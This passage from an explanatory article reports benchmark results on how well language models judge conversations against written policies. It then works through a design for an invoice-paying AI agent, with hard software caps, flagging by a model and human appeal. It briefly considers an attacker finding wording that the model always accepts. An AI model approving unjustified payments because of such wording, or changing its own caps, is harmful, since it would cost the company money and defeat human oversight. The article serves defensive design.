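| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 47.8% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 51.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| With invented concepts | 12.9% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

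Exact match is a strict standard. A model that judged each rule correctly 96 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 rules right in about 52 per cent of conversations and all 29 right in about 31 per cent. Longer policies could therefore explain much of GPT-5.5's drop between the first two levels, but they can't account for the drop to 12.9 per cent, because 33 rules at the same accuracy would give about 26 per cent.

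The kinds of mistake are more informative than the totals. With independent rules, models often reacted to a word without checking who had used it or whether the sentence denied it. When rules had exceptions, models tended to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out. Suppose a shop gives refunds after 30 days only for faulty goods, and a customer writes, "It isn't faulty, I just don't like it." A model that reacts to the word "faulty" would wrongly waive the time limit. When a rule depended on a condition, GPT-5.5 sometimes listed the condition as a broken rule instead of using it to decide whether the other rule applied.

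Judging one rule at a time helped most where rules depended on one another. Part of that gain came from the test software, which gave the model each rule together with the parts of the policy that affected it. This suggests having ordinary software keep track of exceptions and the model answer one narrow question at a time.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people do at this task. Other language models wrote the policies and chose the correct answers by majority vote. Experts agreed with more than 90 per cent of the answers they sampled, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Newer models may also score higher.

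### A payment cap and a judgement call

Suppose a company's agent pays 1,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging £1,000 each. Of these, 990 are justified and ten are fake or inflated. The company wants to limit the size of payments and stop unjustified ones.

A limit on payment size works well as a hard rule because the amount is a number in the payment request, and the software that holds the bank credentials can compare it with a cap of, say, £5,000. Because an agent could split a large payment into small ones, the company also needs a daily cap, say £50,000.

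It is harder to write a rule for whether a payment is justified. Software can check that an order exists, that nobody has already paid the invoice and that the supplier's bank details have not just changed, but it cannot easily determine whether three extra days of repair work were reasonable. A limit of two extra days would block payment to honest repairers who needed three, while a limit of ten would let dishonest ones charge for a week of work they never did.

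A language model could make that judgement. If it flags 80 per cent of the unjustified invoices and 5 per cent of the justified ones, it flags about 58 a month, eight of them correctly. Giving it an absolute veto would leave about 50 justified invoices unpaid every month. If a member of staff instead spends ten minutes checking each flagged invoice, the work takes just under ten hours a month. Two unjustified invoices a month still get through, at a cost of about £2,000.

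These averages would not hold against an attacker who finds wording that the model always accepts. The caps would still limit the loss to £50,000 a day, as long as the model cannot change them. The model should therefore be able to hold back a payment below the caps but never to approve one above them.

Some legitimate invoices will exceed £5,000, so there needs to be a way to appeal to a person, who checks the original invoice and order and pays through a separate bank login that the agent cannot use. If ten invoices a month are that large, staff can examine each one carefully. Lowering the cap to £1,000 would reduce the maximum loss from a single fake invoice, but if 150 invoices a month then needed approval, staff might start approving them without reading them.
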